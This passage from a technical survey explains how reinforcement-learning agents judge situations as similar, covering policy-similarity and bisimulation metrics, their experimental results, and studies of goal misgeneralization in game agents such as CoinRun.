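| Rewards, best policy only | 0 | 154 |
| Best actions (policy similarity) | 1.9 | 0 |

In N20 and F20, the block is equally far from the start and has 37 steps to go. A well-played run earns 1 per step in both and reaches the right edge at the same time, wherever the obstacle stands. The best-policy reward distance between them is therefore zero, although going right in N20 leads to a crash. N20 and F30 require the same actions from here on, but the run from F30 reaches the edge ten steps sooner, so their reward distance is 154. Using this distance thus encourages the agent to treat N20 and F20 as the same situation and N20 and F30 as different ones, which is the opposite of what it should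 learn.

When all actions are compared, the distance between N20 and F20 is no longer zero. It is at least 88, because an agent that goes right for ten steps and then jumps clears the far obstacle but hits the near one. F20 is still closer to N20 than F30 is, mainly because of the large reward at the edge. Without that reward, the all-actions distances from N20 would be about 18 to F20 and 7 to F30, making F30 the closer match. The best-policy reward distance to F20 would still be zero.

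The best actions in N20 and F20 differ at two points. Under policy similarity, the difference now counts as 1, and the difference in ten steps, when the agent should jump in the far game, counts as 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.9. The best actions in N20 and F30 never differ before one of the runs ends. These figures assume that the best policy always chooses "right" in the air, where actions have no effect. If the training runs contained arbitrary choices there, policy similarity would count meaningless differences, as it can wherever several actions are equally good.

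All three definitions correctly give a distance of zero to pictures that differ only in the height of the floor.

### How far a borrowed policy can go wrong

Suppose an agent in a new task finds the training state nearest to its own at every step and does what was best there. Agarwal and colleagues prove a limit on how often this borrowed policy departs from the best one. If the agent starts in state y and the nearest training state is x, the expected discounted sum of the differences between borrowed and best action probabilities is at most

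(1 + γ) / (1 − γ) × d(x, y)

The reason is easiest to see in a game without chance. If the correct actions from x and y first differ k steps from now, that difference alone adds γᵏ to their distance, so a small distance means the first difference is many steps away. As long as the borrowed actions are correct, the agent can still match the successor of y to the successor of x, so it never has to use a worse match than that.

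With γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 199. The discounted sum can never exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative once the distance passes about 0.5. The distance stays below that level only if the first disagreement is at least about 69 steps ahead, but a whole run takes only 57. In this game, the bound is therefore useful only for exact matches, where it guarantees that the agent never departs from the best policy. The bound also measures differences in actions, not lost reward. A single wrong action can end a run here but might not reduce the reward at all in another task.

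No bound of this kind can exist for the best-policy reward distance. That distance is zero between N20 and F20, yet an agent in N20 that borrows its action from F20 goes right and crashes.

The all-actions reward distance does guarantee a limit on the loss from borrowing a policy. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, prove that an agent that borrows an optimal policy loses at most 2/(1 − γ) times the largest distance between any state in the new task and its match. In their tests on random problems with 20 states and 5 actions, this bound held in every trial, while an earlier measure of similarity between tasks failed to limit the loss. The multiplier again weakens the guarantee. With γ = 0.99, a match at distance 88 gives a limit of 17,600, but a perfect run of the jumping game earns only 157 before discounting.

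### From a distance to a representation

The agent can't compute policy similarity in a test task, because that would require knowing the best actions there. Instead, it needs a network that places a new picture near the right training pictures. The metric can only guide how the network arranges the training pictures, in the hope that the network will also place new ones correctly.

Agarwal and colleagues adapted *contrastive learning*. For each picture from one training task, they find the nearest picture from another task according to the metric. Training then pulls the representations of these two pictures together and pushes those of other pairs apart. Each pair also gets a kernel-like score that falls as the distance between its pictures grows.

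Agarwal reports the share of the 268 test tasks that each method solved, averaged over 100 training runs. In the "wide" grid, the training layouts are spread out, so most test layouts lie between them. In the "narrow" grid, the training layouts are close together, so the agent has to extrapolate. In the "random" grid, they are chosen at random.

| Method | Wide grid | Narrow grid | Random grid |
|---|---|---|---|
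| Regularisation | 17.2% | 10.2% | 9.3% |
| Policy similarity | 33.6% | 9.3% | 37.7% |
| Image augmentation | 50.7% | 33.7% | 71.3% |
| Image augmentation and reward-based metric | 41.4% | 17.4% | 33.4% |
| Image augmentation and policy similarity | 87.0% | 52.4% | 83.4% |

Regularisation covers general methods to discourage memorisation, such as randomly switching off parts of the network during training. Image augmentation means training on randomly altered copies of the pictures. The reward-based metric is the version that follows the best policy.

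Adding the reward-based metric to augmentation made the agent worse on all three grids. On the wide grid, the loss of 9.3 points is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. On the random grid, the metric cut the success rate by more than half. The example with N20 and F20 suggests that the metric partly undoes the effect of augmentation, because it groups pictures by the block's position, which the agent needs to ignore.

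Policy similarity raised the wide-grid result from 50.7% to 87.0%, or from about 136 solved tasks to 233. But on the narrow grid without augmentation it solved only 9.3%, slightly less than regularisation. This is probably because the metric correctly matches the 18 training layouts with one another but doesn't determine how the network represents an obstacle far outside the range it has seen. Augmentation affects how the network responds to images in general, and combining the two methods raised the narrow-grid result to 52.4%.

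The method of building the representation mattered as much as the metric. Instead of using contrastive learning, one can train the network until the distance between two representations equals the distance between the two states. When Agarwal and colleagues did this with policy similarity on the wide grid, with augmentation, the result fell from 87.0% to 17.5%, far below the 50.7% for augmentation alone. A correct notion of similarity can therefore do harm if training builds it into the network badly. Part of the problem may be that reproducing every distance is harder than getting the nearest neighbours right.

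Plots of the representations fit these results. With policy similarity and contrastive learning, pictures with the same gap lay close together, even when they came from different tasks. This grouping disappeared when the researchers replaced either the metric or the contrastive training. The successful network also separated pictures before the jump from those after it, when the agent's actions no longer affect the outcome.

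### Grouping by actions or by values

Policy similarity would not prevent the harmful merge of A and B in the three-state problem. Going right is the best action in both states and ends the episode, so the distance between them is zero. A learner that bootstraps from their shared row would still choose the wrong action in S.

The jumping agent avoids the problem because it learns by imitation. Its training data already contain the best action for each picture, so it never has to compare the values of the states that an action leads to. In *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu and Fergus (2021) argue that estimating values accurately takes more information than choosing the best action. If one network does both, the extra information can lead the policy to rely on details that don't carry over to new tasks, so they use a separate network for each.

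Agarwal and colleagues ask whether an agent should group states by rewards or by actions, and they note that research on human learning usually assumes groups based on rewards. The answer seems to depend on how the agent will use the groups. To average past returns, it should group states with similar returns, but to reuse a choice from another task, it should group states with the same best action.

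### Image augmentation as a claim about sameness

Image augmentation also defines similarity, though without an explicit distance. A designer who trains an agent to choose the same action for a picture and an altered copy is assuming that the alteration doesn't matter for the choice. A designer who places the game screen at random positions, as in the 2018 experiment, is assuming that absolute position is irrelevant.

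The 2021 experiment used random convolution, which passes each picture through a small filter with random settings, changing the colours but leaving the objects where they are. Another common method, random overlay, blends the picture with an unrelated photograph. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares the two on simulated control tasks. Random convolution worked better when the test scenes had new colours, and random overlay worked better when they had moving video backgrounds. Each method helped most with the kind of change it had trained the agent to ignore. Both are still in use, for example in *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026).

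In the jumping game, the test layouts differ from the training layouts in position and height, not in colour. Random convolution still helped a lot, probably because constantly changing the pixel values makes it harder to memorise individual pictures.

The claim behind an augmentation can be false. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) gives the example of random colour changes, which leave the identity of most objects intact but can turn a red traffic light green while the training label stays the same. Echchahed and Castro warn that augmentations unsuited to the task may prevent an agent from learning critical features. They describe a method that measures how strongly each pixel affects the agent's output and alters only the pixels with little effect. This method protects a critical feature only if the agent already responds to it.

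### Red and green obstacles

Agarwal and colleagues tested this weakness with a coloured version of the game. The agent has to jump over red obstacles but strike green ones. At a gap of 14 pixels, it should jump if the obstacle is red and keep going right if it is green.

Random convolution randomises the colours, so a picture with a red obstacle can look the same as one with a green obstacle, even though the training data pair red with jumping and green with going right. The augmentation has created aliasing, although the original pictures contained all the necessary information. An agent that can't tell the colours apart can still strike every green obstacle by always going right, but it will then fail on every red one.

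The agent with random convolution solved only 6.2% of the red test tasks, compared with 37.9% with policy similarity. The metric distinguishes red from green obstacles at the critical gap because the best actions differ there. It also assigns a distance of zero between pictures that look very different, such as one before a green obstacle and one after the agent has jumped over a red one, because the agent should go right at every step in both cases. Treating these pictures as the same is harmless for an agent that only has to choose actions.

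The metric did not need a hand-written rule that colour was irrelevant in the original game and essential in the new one, because this followed from the optimal runs. The agent still failed on more than 60% of the red tasks. Grouping the training pictures correctly was again not enough to make the network treat unseen layouts correctly.

### The need for good policies

To use policy similarity, the designer needs to know how to act in the task instead of which features matter. This is easy in the jumping game, where a short calculation gives the right moment to jump in every training layout. Many new tasks have no known solution, and finding one may be the reason for training an agent.

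The training policies don't have to be perfect. Agarwal and colleagues also tried policies that took the best action with probability 1 − ε and made random mistakes otherwise, and the method still worked well. A policy that is consistently wrong in one part of a task would be a harder test, because the metric would match states where the policy makes the same mistake.

An agent that learns from scratch could compute the distances from its current policies instead of the best ones, and update them as it improves. At first, the distances would give it no guidance. If the policies still choose between right and jump with equal probability in every picture, the distance between any two states is zero.

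## Learned similarity metrics under visual distraction

Suppose a simulated robot has to learn to walk from camera images while a video of street traffic plays behind it. Its next movement should depend on its pose, not on the traffic. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (Zhang, McAllister and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method for such tasks, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC). Policy similarity requires good policies in advance, but DBC measures distances under the agent's current policy and updates them as the agent improves.

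DBC compares rewards instead of actions, as did the distance that grouped the wrong pictures in the jumping game. In that game the obstacle moved from task to task, but here the task stays the same and only the background changes. Two pictures of the same pose should lead to the same rewards whatever is playing behind the robot, so the distance between them should be zero. Zhang and colleagues train an *encoder*, the part of the network that turns a picture into a representation, so that the distance between two representations matches the reward-based distance between the pictures. If the training succeeds, the background no longer affects the representation.

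### The metric loss and the prediction loss

A *loss* is a number that measures error, which training reduces by adjusting the network. DBC stores the agent's past steps and pairs them at random. For steps i and j, the metric loss is

(‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖₁ − |rᵢ − rⱼ| − γ W₂(P̂ᵢ, P̂ⱼ))²

The first term is the current distance between the two representations, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between their components. The other two terms form the target for that distance. |rᵢ − rⱼ| is the difference between the recorded rewards. P̂ᵢ is a second network's prediction of the next representation, with a bell curve for each component. W₂ is a version of the Wasserstein distance that is easy to compute for bell curves. When the curves are equally wide, it is the straight-line distance between their centres.

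Suppose the representations are (2, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), so their L1 distance is 2. The rewards are 0.8 and 0.3, which differ by 0.5, and the predicted next representations are 1 apart. With γ = 0.99, the target is 0.5 + 0.99 = 1.49, and the loss is (2 − 1.49)², or about 0.26. Training holds the target fixed and moves the two representations slightly closer together.

Two pictures of the same pose may have equal rewards, but an untrained encoder still gives them different representations because of the background. Suppose these representations are 2 apart. If the predicted next representations are also 2 apart, the target distance is 1.98. Even if the encoder matched its target exactly each time, the distance would shrink by only 1% per round and take 69 rounds to halve. Like other kinds of bootstrapping, the method carries early errors into later targets.

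DBC also has a prediction loss, which works on one recorded step at a time:

(P̂(zₜ, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁)²

DBC's loss for predicting the next representation trains the prediction network, but it also changes the encoder. A background that changes at random can't be predicted, so an encoder that leaves it out can reduce this loss without comparing any two situations. The agent's reinforcement learning loss also shapes the encoder, and the published code adds a loss for predicting rewards. When a DBC agent ignores the background, any of these losses could be responsible.

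### The original evidence

Zhang and colleagues tested DBC on nine tasks from the DeepMind Control suite, a standard set of simulated robots. On plain backgrounds, a method that learns by reconstructing camera images generally did best. With natural videos in the background, DBC did substantially better than the alternatives.

On a simulated motorway with clouds, shadows and changing light, DBC drove an average of 179 metres, compared with 123 for soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that learns directly from the task's rewards. DeepMDP, which predicts rewards and next representations but has no metric loss, drove 107 metres. The robot experiments did not include SAC, so they don't show how much an agent needs a special method to ignore a video.

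An encoder trained on walking also worked for standing and running. Zhang and colleagues expect it to fail at picking up objects, because objects don't affect the reward for walking, so the encoder would ignore them. A distance based on one task's rewards can therefore lead an agent to merge situations that it should distinguish in another task.

In *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control*, Tomar, Mishra and colleagues (2021) found that a simple agent that predicts rewards and next representations outperformed DBC on tasks with distractions. DBC's lead author was a co-author of the paper.

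### A study of 370 configurations

Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*. They tested five methods with a metric loss against two baselines, SAC and DeepMDP. The five methods were DBC; DBC-normed, which limits the length of DBC's representations; and three later methods, MICo, SimSR and RAP.

In 20 state-based tasks, the agent received the robot's joint positions and similar measurements, mixed with meaningless random numbers. In 14 pixel-based tasks, it received pictures with various backgrounds. Varying the noise gave 370 combinations of task and setting:

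| Input and distraction | Tasks | Settings | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements with added random numbers | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Measurements scrambled together with random numbers | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| Pictures, same kind of background in training and testing | 14 | 6 | 84 |
| Pictures, new backgrounds in testing | 14 | 4 | 56 |

Each state-based combination had 12 training runs and each pixel-based one had 5.

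Earlier studies mostly compared rewards, which depend on much more than the encoder. Luo and colleagues therefore introduced the *denoising factor*, which measures directly how well an encoder filters out distractions:

DF = (Neg − Pos) / (Neg + Pos)

Pos is the average distance between the representations of two observations with the same relevant state but different noise, and Neg is the same average for two observations drawn at random from the agent's experience. If the same pose in front of two backgrounds gives representations 0.5 apart on average, and random pairs are 2 apart, the factor is (2 − 0.5) / (2 + 0.5) = 0.6. The factor is 0 when changing only the background moves the representation as far, on average, as switching to a random observation, and 1 when the background has no effect.

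The factor is better at detecting splitting errors than merging errors. An encoder that kept only the height of the robot's torso and ignored its legs would also score 1, because Pos would be zero and Neg would not. A high factor therefore needs to be read alongside the agent's reward.

### Strong baselines and an easy test

SimSR did best on most state-based tasks and RAP on most pixel-based ones. SAC and DeepMDP performed well on both, while DBC was consistently the worst of the seven methods.

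The usual test in this field, greyscale video behind the robot, was barely harder than a clean background for SAC and DeepMDP, even though the video replaces between 93% and nearly 100% of the pixels. This may be because a coloured robot stands out against a grey background. SAC also lost little reward when the test videos were unseen, so a metric loss has little to improve. Unseen colour videos caused a much larger drop. When training and test conditions matched, random noise in every background pixel was the hardest setting.

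All seven methods had trouble with new still background images. In that setting, the background was a single image throughout training. The agent never saw the same pose against two backgrounds, so it had no evidence that the background was irrelevant.

### Normalisation and prediction

SimSR's lead on the state-based tasks could have come from its distance measure, but SimSR also rescales every representation to the same length and predicts next representations. To separate these factors, Luo and colleagues gave all seven methods *layer normalisation*, which rescales the components of each representation to a standard average and spread. They tested the methods on six tasks with 32 random inputs of standard deviation 8. The table gives average scores out of 1,000 across the six tasks, calculated from their results.

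| Method | Metric loss | Predicts next representation | Without layer normalisation | With layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | no | no | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | no | yes | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | yes | yes | 226 | 312 |
| DBC-normed | yes | yes | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | yes | no | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | yes | yes | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | yes | yes | 776 | 772 |

DeepMDP more than doubled its score and matched SimSR. On one task, in which a robot finger has to turn an object to a small target, its score rose from 168 to 926. Removing the prediction loss from a version of SimSR sharply reduced its performance. Much of the advantage that seemed to come from a better measure of similarity therefore came from prediction and normalisation.

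RAP's success on images is also weak evidence for metric learning. Its published settings give the angle between two representations almost no weight in calculating the distance between them. Luo and colleagues, who used the same settings, say this "almost disables metric learning".

### The metric loss on its own

Luo and colleagues then trained a second encoder that did not influence the agent's behaviour. A SAC agent collected the data for every method, and the second encoder learned from one chosen loss at a time. Collecting the data this way also kept the comparison of denoising factors fair, since the factor depends on which situations the agent visits.

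The metric losses filtered out some noise, but the prediction loss alone filtered out more. Adding a metric loss to the prediction loss generally brought no improvement. Layer normalisation helped the prediction loss a lot and the metric losses only a little.

This is the most direct evidence against the original explanation of DBC's success, though it has limits. The experiments cover simulated robots trained with SAC, mostly on movement tasks. The researchers used published settings that earlier work had tuned for images, even on the state-based tasks, and simplified some methods to make the comparison fair. Better tuning might help the metric losses, but they would have to improve on a faster alternative. On images, each DBC update took about 2.0 times as long as a SAC update, compared with 1.4 times for DeepMDP.

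### Why the distances go wrong in practice

Luo and colleagues prove that the exact bisimulation metric, which compares all actions, assigns a distance of zero to any two observations that differ only in irrelevant noise. The proof assumes the noise changes independently of the task and never affects the reward. Comparing all actions is impractical for a robot with continuous movements, so all five methods use distances that depend on the current policy.

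Such distances can depend on the background even when the policy is optimal. Suppose that, with γ = 0.9, one action earns 9 immediately and another earns 10 one step later. Both are worth 9, so an optimal policy could choose the first in front of one background video and the second in front of another. The distance between images of the same pose against the two videos is then 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18. The distance is guaranteed to be zero only if the policy already ignores the background, which is what the distance was meant to help the agent learn.

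Another problem is that the definition uses the expected reward under the current policy, but the loss uses single rewards recorded under older policies. If the robot once earned 0.9 in a certain pose and later earned 0.4 in the same pose after a different movement, the loss treats the two records as at least 0.5 apart. Errors in the predicted next representations distort the target further, and the other losses may change the encoder in conflicting ways.

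MICo uses the recorded next states of two steps instead of predicting them, which amounts to pairing possible next states independently. Suppose a situation leads with equal probability to either of two states that are 4 apart, and each state is at distance zero from itself. Two steps from that situation then lead to states that are 2 apart on average. MICo can therefore assign a positive distance between a situation and itself, which is consistent with its low denoising factor.

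The published DBC code also doesn't match the method's formula. According to the equations Luo and colleagues extracted from the code, it squares and halves small differences between current representations but takes the absolute value of differences between predicted ones. If every component differs by 0.1 in both the current and predicted representations, the current distance counts as 0.005 and the target as 0.099. The loss then pushes two pictures of the same pose apart instead of together. This may be one reason for DBC's poor results. DBC-normed, which treats small differences the same way on both sides, did much better, although it also limits the length of its representations.

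### Learning from a fixed dataset

An agent that keeps acting can eventually discover that a distance is wrong, but in *offline* reinforcement learning it can't, because it learns from a fixed set of recorded experience. In *Understanding and Addressing the Pitfalls of Bisimulation-based Representations in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zang, Li and colleagues (2023) investigated why metric methods do badly in this setting.

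They attribute this to missing transitions. Suppose two recorded situations both earn a reward of zero, and their true distance is also zero. The dataset contains the next situation in each case but not what happened after it. An encoder could place the two situations 5 apart and their successors 5/γ apart. The discounted distance between the successors is then 5, so the metric loss is zero although the distance is wrong. The loss would also be zero with any other number in place of 5. An encoder can therefore have a low training loss without having learned the right distances.

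Zang and colleagues propose replacing the usual average in the loss with an *expectile*, a kind of average that weights errors on one side more heavily than on the other. The ordinary average of 0 and 10 is 5, but if values above the estimate count nine times as much as values below it, the expectile is 9. Adjusting this weight lets the method estimate distances from recorded pairs while relying less on pairs that the data don't cover.

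They also rescale the rewards. If rewards differ by at most 1 and γ is 0.99, the distance between two situations can be as large as 100. SimSR measures distance by the angle between two representations, so its distance can never exceed 2. Reward differences would have to shrink by a factor of 50 for every possible distance to fit within that limit.

With these changes, MICo and SimSR performed better on two collections of offline tasks, one with measurements as input and one with images. The expectile can limit the damage from missing transitions but can't recover the transitions themselves.

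### Revised metrics

Some researchers have responded to these weaknesses by changing the definition of distance. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with an example of a merging error. In each of two situations, the policy chooses at random between an action with reward 0 and one with reward 1. The rewarded action differs between the situations, but the average reward is 0.5 in both, and the old metric puts them at distance zero.

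The revised metric compares individual rewards before averaging. The four equally likely pairs of rewards differ by 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the reward term becomes 0.5. But it is also 0.5 when a situation is compared with itself, because two random choices can earn different rewards. Under a policy that chooses at random, the metric could therefore separate two pictures of the same pose again.

The training procedure partly avoids this by comparing situations together with the actions taken in them. This also removes one problem with old data, since a recorded reward belongs to the recorded action whichever policy chose it. The researchers also replaced the fixed weights of the reward difference and the next-state distance with a weight that the network learns. Because training adjusts this weight to reduce the metric loss, it may settle on a value that makes distances easiest to fit, even if another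 value would make them more useful.

They added the old and revised metrics to DrQ-v2, a method that learns from pictures with image augmentation. These are the average scores across nine robot tasks, calculated from their results:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 alone | 401 |
| With original MICo | 298 |
| With original SimSR | 311 |
| With revised MICo | 527 |
| With revised SimSR | 513 |
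| TACO | 560 |

The original versions of SimSR and MICo each made DrQ-v2 worse on seven of the nine tasks. The revised SimSR improved on DrQ-v2 in all nine, and the revised MICo did so in eight. The reversal is large, but the metric methods had only three runs per task and the DrQ-v2 scores came from an earlier paper. TACO, which has no bisimulation metric, had the highest average. It trains representations of the current state and planned actions to carry information about future states, so its success is further evidence that prediction helps.

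These tests used the standard backgrounds, so they don't show whether the revised metric filters out distractions. Removing either the learned weight or the network that combines situations with actions usually lowered scores in tests on three tasks, which suggests both contribute.

*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses tasks in which rewards are rare. If the agent has never earned a reward, every recorded reward difference is zero, and the metric puts all situations at distance zero. Training then pushes the encoder to merge all situations, including those the agent must tell apart to find its first reward.

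TEB replaces recorded rewards with random samples from a network's predictions. The network predicts the total reward over several steps, so a rare success can also affect the distances between earlier situations. The predictions always keep some random spread, which prevents the distances from collapsing to zero. If two predictions have the same average and a standard deviation of 0.1, their samples differ by about 0.11 on average. This is equally true for two pictures of the same state, so the proof that distances stay above zero doesn't show that the distances reflect relevant differences.

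TEB outperformed the alternatives on six robot manipulation tasks with camera input, reaching best success rates of 87.9% at pulling an object with a stick and 98.4% at pushing one back. It also rewards the agent for exploring situations that are unusual under the metric. When Liang and colleagues removed this bonus, predicted rewards still worked better than recorded ones on most of the three tasks they tested. In a separate test that used the metric only for the exploration bonus, and not to train an encoder, TEB visited 87% of one maze, compared with 71% for the best earlier method.

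TEB also includes a loss for predicting the next state. The comparison of predicted and recorded rewards supports the new reward term, but it doesn't show how much the metric loss adds beyond next-state prediction. Measuring that would require training with and without the metric loss on distracting backgrounds, while keeping next-state prediction and layer normalisation in both cases. The main experiments on the two revised metrics don't include this test.

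## Game agents that learn the wrong goal from correlated features

DBC and its successors train a network to match an explicit distance between situations. Most game-playing agents instead learn from reward alone, so which situations they treat as similar depends on the features their networks learn. If two features always appear together in training, the agent's score doesn't show which one it relies on. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on games with such paired features and then separated the pairs. The agents still played skilfully but often pursued the wrong goal.

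### A coin at the end of every level

In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't memorise a route. Researchers trained agents with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then tested them on new levels with the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

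Unlike the agent that memorised screen positions in the jumping game, which crashed when the obstacle moved, the CoinRun agents kept their skills but used them to reach the wrong place. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent still acts capably in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The CoinRun agents pursued a *proxy goal*, "go right", which produces the same behaviour as "reach the coin" in training but can produce different behaviour later. They misjudged similarity in two ways. They treated the end of a level without a coin like the end of a level with one, and they failed to apply what they had learned about coins at the end of a level to a coin in the middle.

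An agent running to the right will sometimes hit a coin by accident, so the researchers measured how often it would have missed an invisible one. Their agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and a network with memory. Their agents earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

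### A corner, a colour and a key

Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in three maze games. In the first, the agent is a mouse looking for cheese, which was always in the upper right corner during training. When the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse still went to the corner.

In the second maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so it couldn't rely on position. It then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting those where the red line blocked the way to the gem. Whether the agent learned the wrong goal depends on whether the designer wanted it to collect lines or yellow things.

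In the third game, the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests. Only opening a chest earns a reward, and each chest uses up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. With six keys and three chests, the last three keys are useless, but the agent treated them like useful ones and went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest.

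### Why the training reward cannot separate the goals

In CoinRun's training levels, the coin is at the right-hand end, so an agent that heads for the coin and an agent that heads for the end can take exactly the same actions and earn the same reward at the same time. The learning algorithm then receives the same data from both, and training on more levels of this kind would not distinguish the two goals. The reward function is still correct, since it gives no reward for reaching an end without a coin.

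Shah and colleagues describe an assistant that learns to book flights from Alice's past choices. It scores each flight on its price, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. Alice once chose a nonstop night flight costing 7 over a night flight with one stop costing 4 and a daytime flight with one stop costing 8. Her true weights are −1 for each unit of price, −5 for a stop and −3 for flying at night, so the three flights score −10, −12 and −13. But weights of 1, −5 and 2 give scores of 9, 1 and 3, so the same flight scores highest. An assistant with these weights matches her choice, but it will favour expensive night flights whenever the number of stops is equal.

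### What breaks the tie

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy if it is easier to learn than the intended goal. For example, "go right" doesn't require the agent to recognize a coin. A proxy can also be denser, meaning it gives more frequent signs of progress. The agent may have learned to pursue keys for this reason, since it collects a key before it can open a chest. The researchers did not vary ease and density separately, so these explanations remain plausible guesses.

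A third possible cause, with more direct evidence, is a network's bias towards some features. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built a maze where the cheese usually lies on a dish during training. The agent's input is a stack of grids that mark the positions of the walls, the mouse, the cheese and the dish. When the dish had one grid, like the cheese, agents were fairly likely to learn to seek the cheese even if few training levels had the cheese away from the dish. Adding identical copies of the dish's grid gave the agent no new information but made the dish a stronger feature, and ordinary training became much more likely to produce agents that sought the dish.

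Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents for *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* and found that the preference for the yellow gem, which looks like a bias towards colour over shape, has a more arbitrary cause. They noticed that the original game shrinks each picture before the agent receives it, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time, so they built a simpler maze where both shapes stay visible. Most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many agents preferred the line while others preferred the gem, although their training differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting parameters and the training levels.

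The agent receives each picture as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent that learned to find the yellow line through the green channel can't detect a red line that way, so it goes to the yellow gem. A green line and a yellow gem both show up in the green channel, so the agent chooses between them by shape. On black backgrounds, differences in how strongly agents preferred green lines to red ones accounted for 56% of the variation in their preference for the yellow gem over the red line, so the choice of channel explains much, but not all, of the result.

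In another set of mazes, shape usually affected agents' choices more than colour did. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach one object, such as a red cross, and tested them with 276 pairs of objects. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses of any colour to red objects of other shapes, but one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects of other shapes to diamonds of other colours.

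Brown and Young fitted a model that predicts such preferences from an agent's training. If the agent starts with no preferences and trains on an object g, the model gives another object x the following share of g's value:

xᵀMg / gᵀMg

Here x and g are lists with a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for each it lacks. The table M, fitted to the behaviour of 298 agents, contains a number for every pair of features. For a red cross, the denominator is the sum of 4.52 for red, 8.88 for cross and twice −0.41 for the interaction between them, or about 12.6. The numerator for a black cross is 8.7, so training on the red cross gives a black cross 69% of the red cross's value. A red ring gets 25%. M thus describes a similarity measure that no designer specified. Its numbers apply to one type of network and learning algorithm in one kind of maze.

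Earlier training can also influence which features an agent learns to value. When Brown and Young trained agents on two objects in turn, the agents still valued features of the first object after the second stage. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents learned to value the second object's new feature much less than if they shared none. For example, an agent trained on a red cross and then a red ring would value rings less than if the cross had not been red.

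### Two proxies in one agent

Langosco and colleagues' agents have an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates values that the learning algorithm uses to judge how well those actions turned out. Both use features from the same network, but in CoinRun they learned different proxies.

The critic gave much higher values to pictures from the end of a level than to earlier ones. Across 950 pictures, the presence of a visible coin made no significant difference to these values. To test what goal the actor was pursuing, the researchers let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an actor following the critic's proxy would have stayed there. Instead, the agent kept moving right in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall.

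The actor's goal therefore fits "move right" better than "reach the wall", at least in this test. So correcting the critic might not be enough, because even if its estimates were right everywhere, the actor could have learned a simpler rule that worked equally well on the training levels.

### Random coins in a few levels

Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun. In those levels, an agent that always runs to the end misses many coins, so reaching the end no longer earns the same reward as getting the coin. Shah and colleagues spread the coins over only the last fifth of each training level, and the agents still learned to find coins anywhere in a level. This is probably because an agent heading for the end can jump over a coin just before the end and miss it.

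A little variety in training can be enough in one game, but the corner maze required more. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. Agents became better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they still relied partly on location until the region was quite large.

Adding variety also requires the designer to know which features to separate. Random colours would discourage the agent in the second maze from relying on yellow, but they would hide a feature that another task might need, just as the augmentations in the jumping game would.

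### Looking for levels where the goals conflict

Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a way to find the useful levels automatically. They call a level *distinguishing* if an agent can pursue the proxy goal perfectly there and still do badly on the true goal. To detect such levels without knowing the proxy, their method uses *regret*, the difference between the best possible expected return in a level and the return the agent can expect:

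regret = best possible return − agent's return

Suppose the cheese gives a reward of 1, the discount factor is 0.999, and the agent always goes to the corner and stays there.

| Level | Best possible return | Return from going to the corner | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner, ten steps away | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere, ten steps away | 0.991 | 0 | 0.991 |
| Cheese walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

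If 1% of training levels are like the second row and the rest are like the first, always going to the corner lowers average return by less than 0.01. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average can therefore produce an agent that ignores the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that if the share of levels that distinguish the two goals is no larger than the error that training tolerates, some policy within that error pursues the proxy goal. Whether training finds such a policy depends on the biases described above.

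*Minimax regret* training instead looks for the policy whose largest regret in any level is as small as possible. An adversary chooses the levels where the agent's regret is highest, so an agent that always goes to the corner would face levels like those in the second row until it learned to seek the cheese. An agent that can see the whole level could in principle act perfectly in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training gets within ε of that, the agent loses at most ε in any level, and therefore at most ε on average over any mixture of levels.

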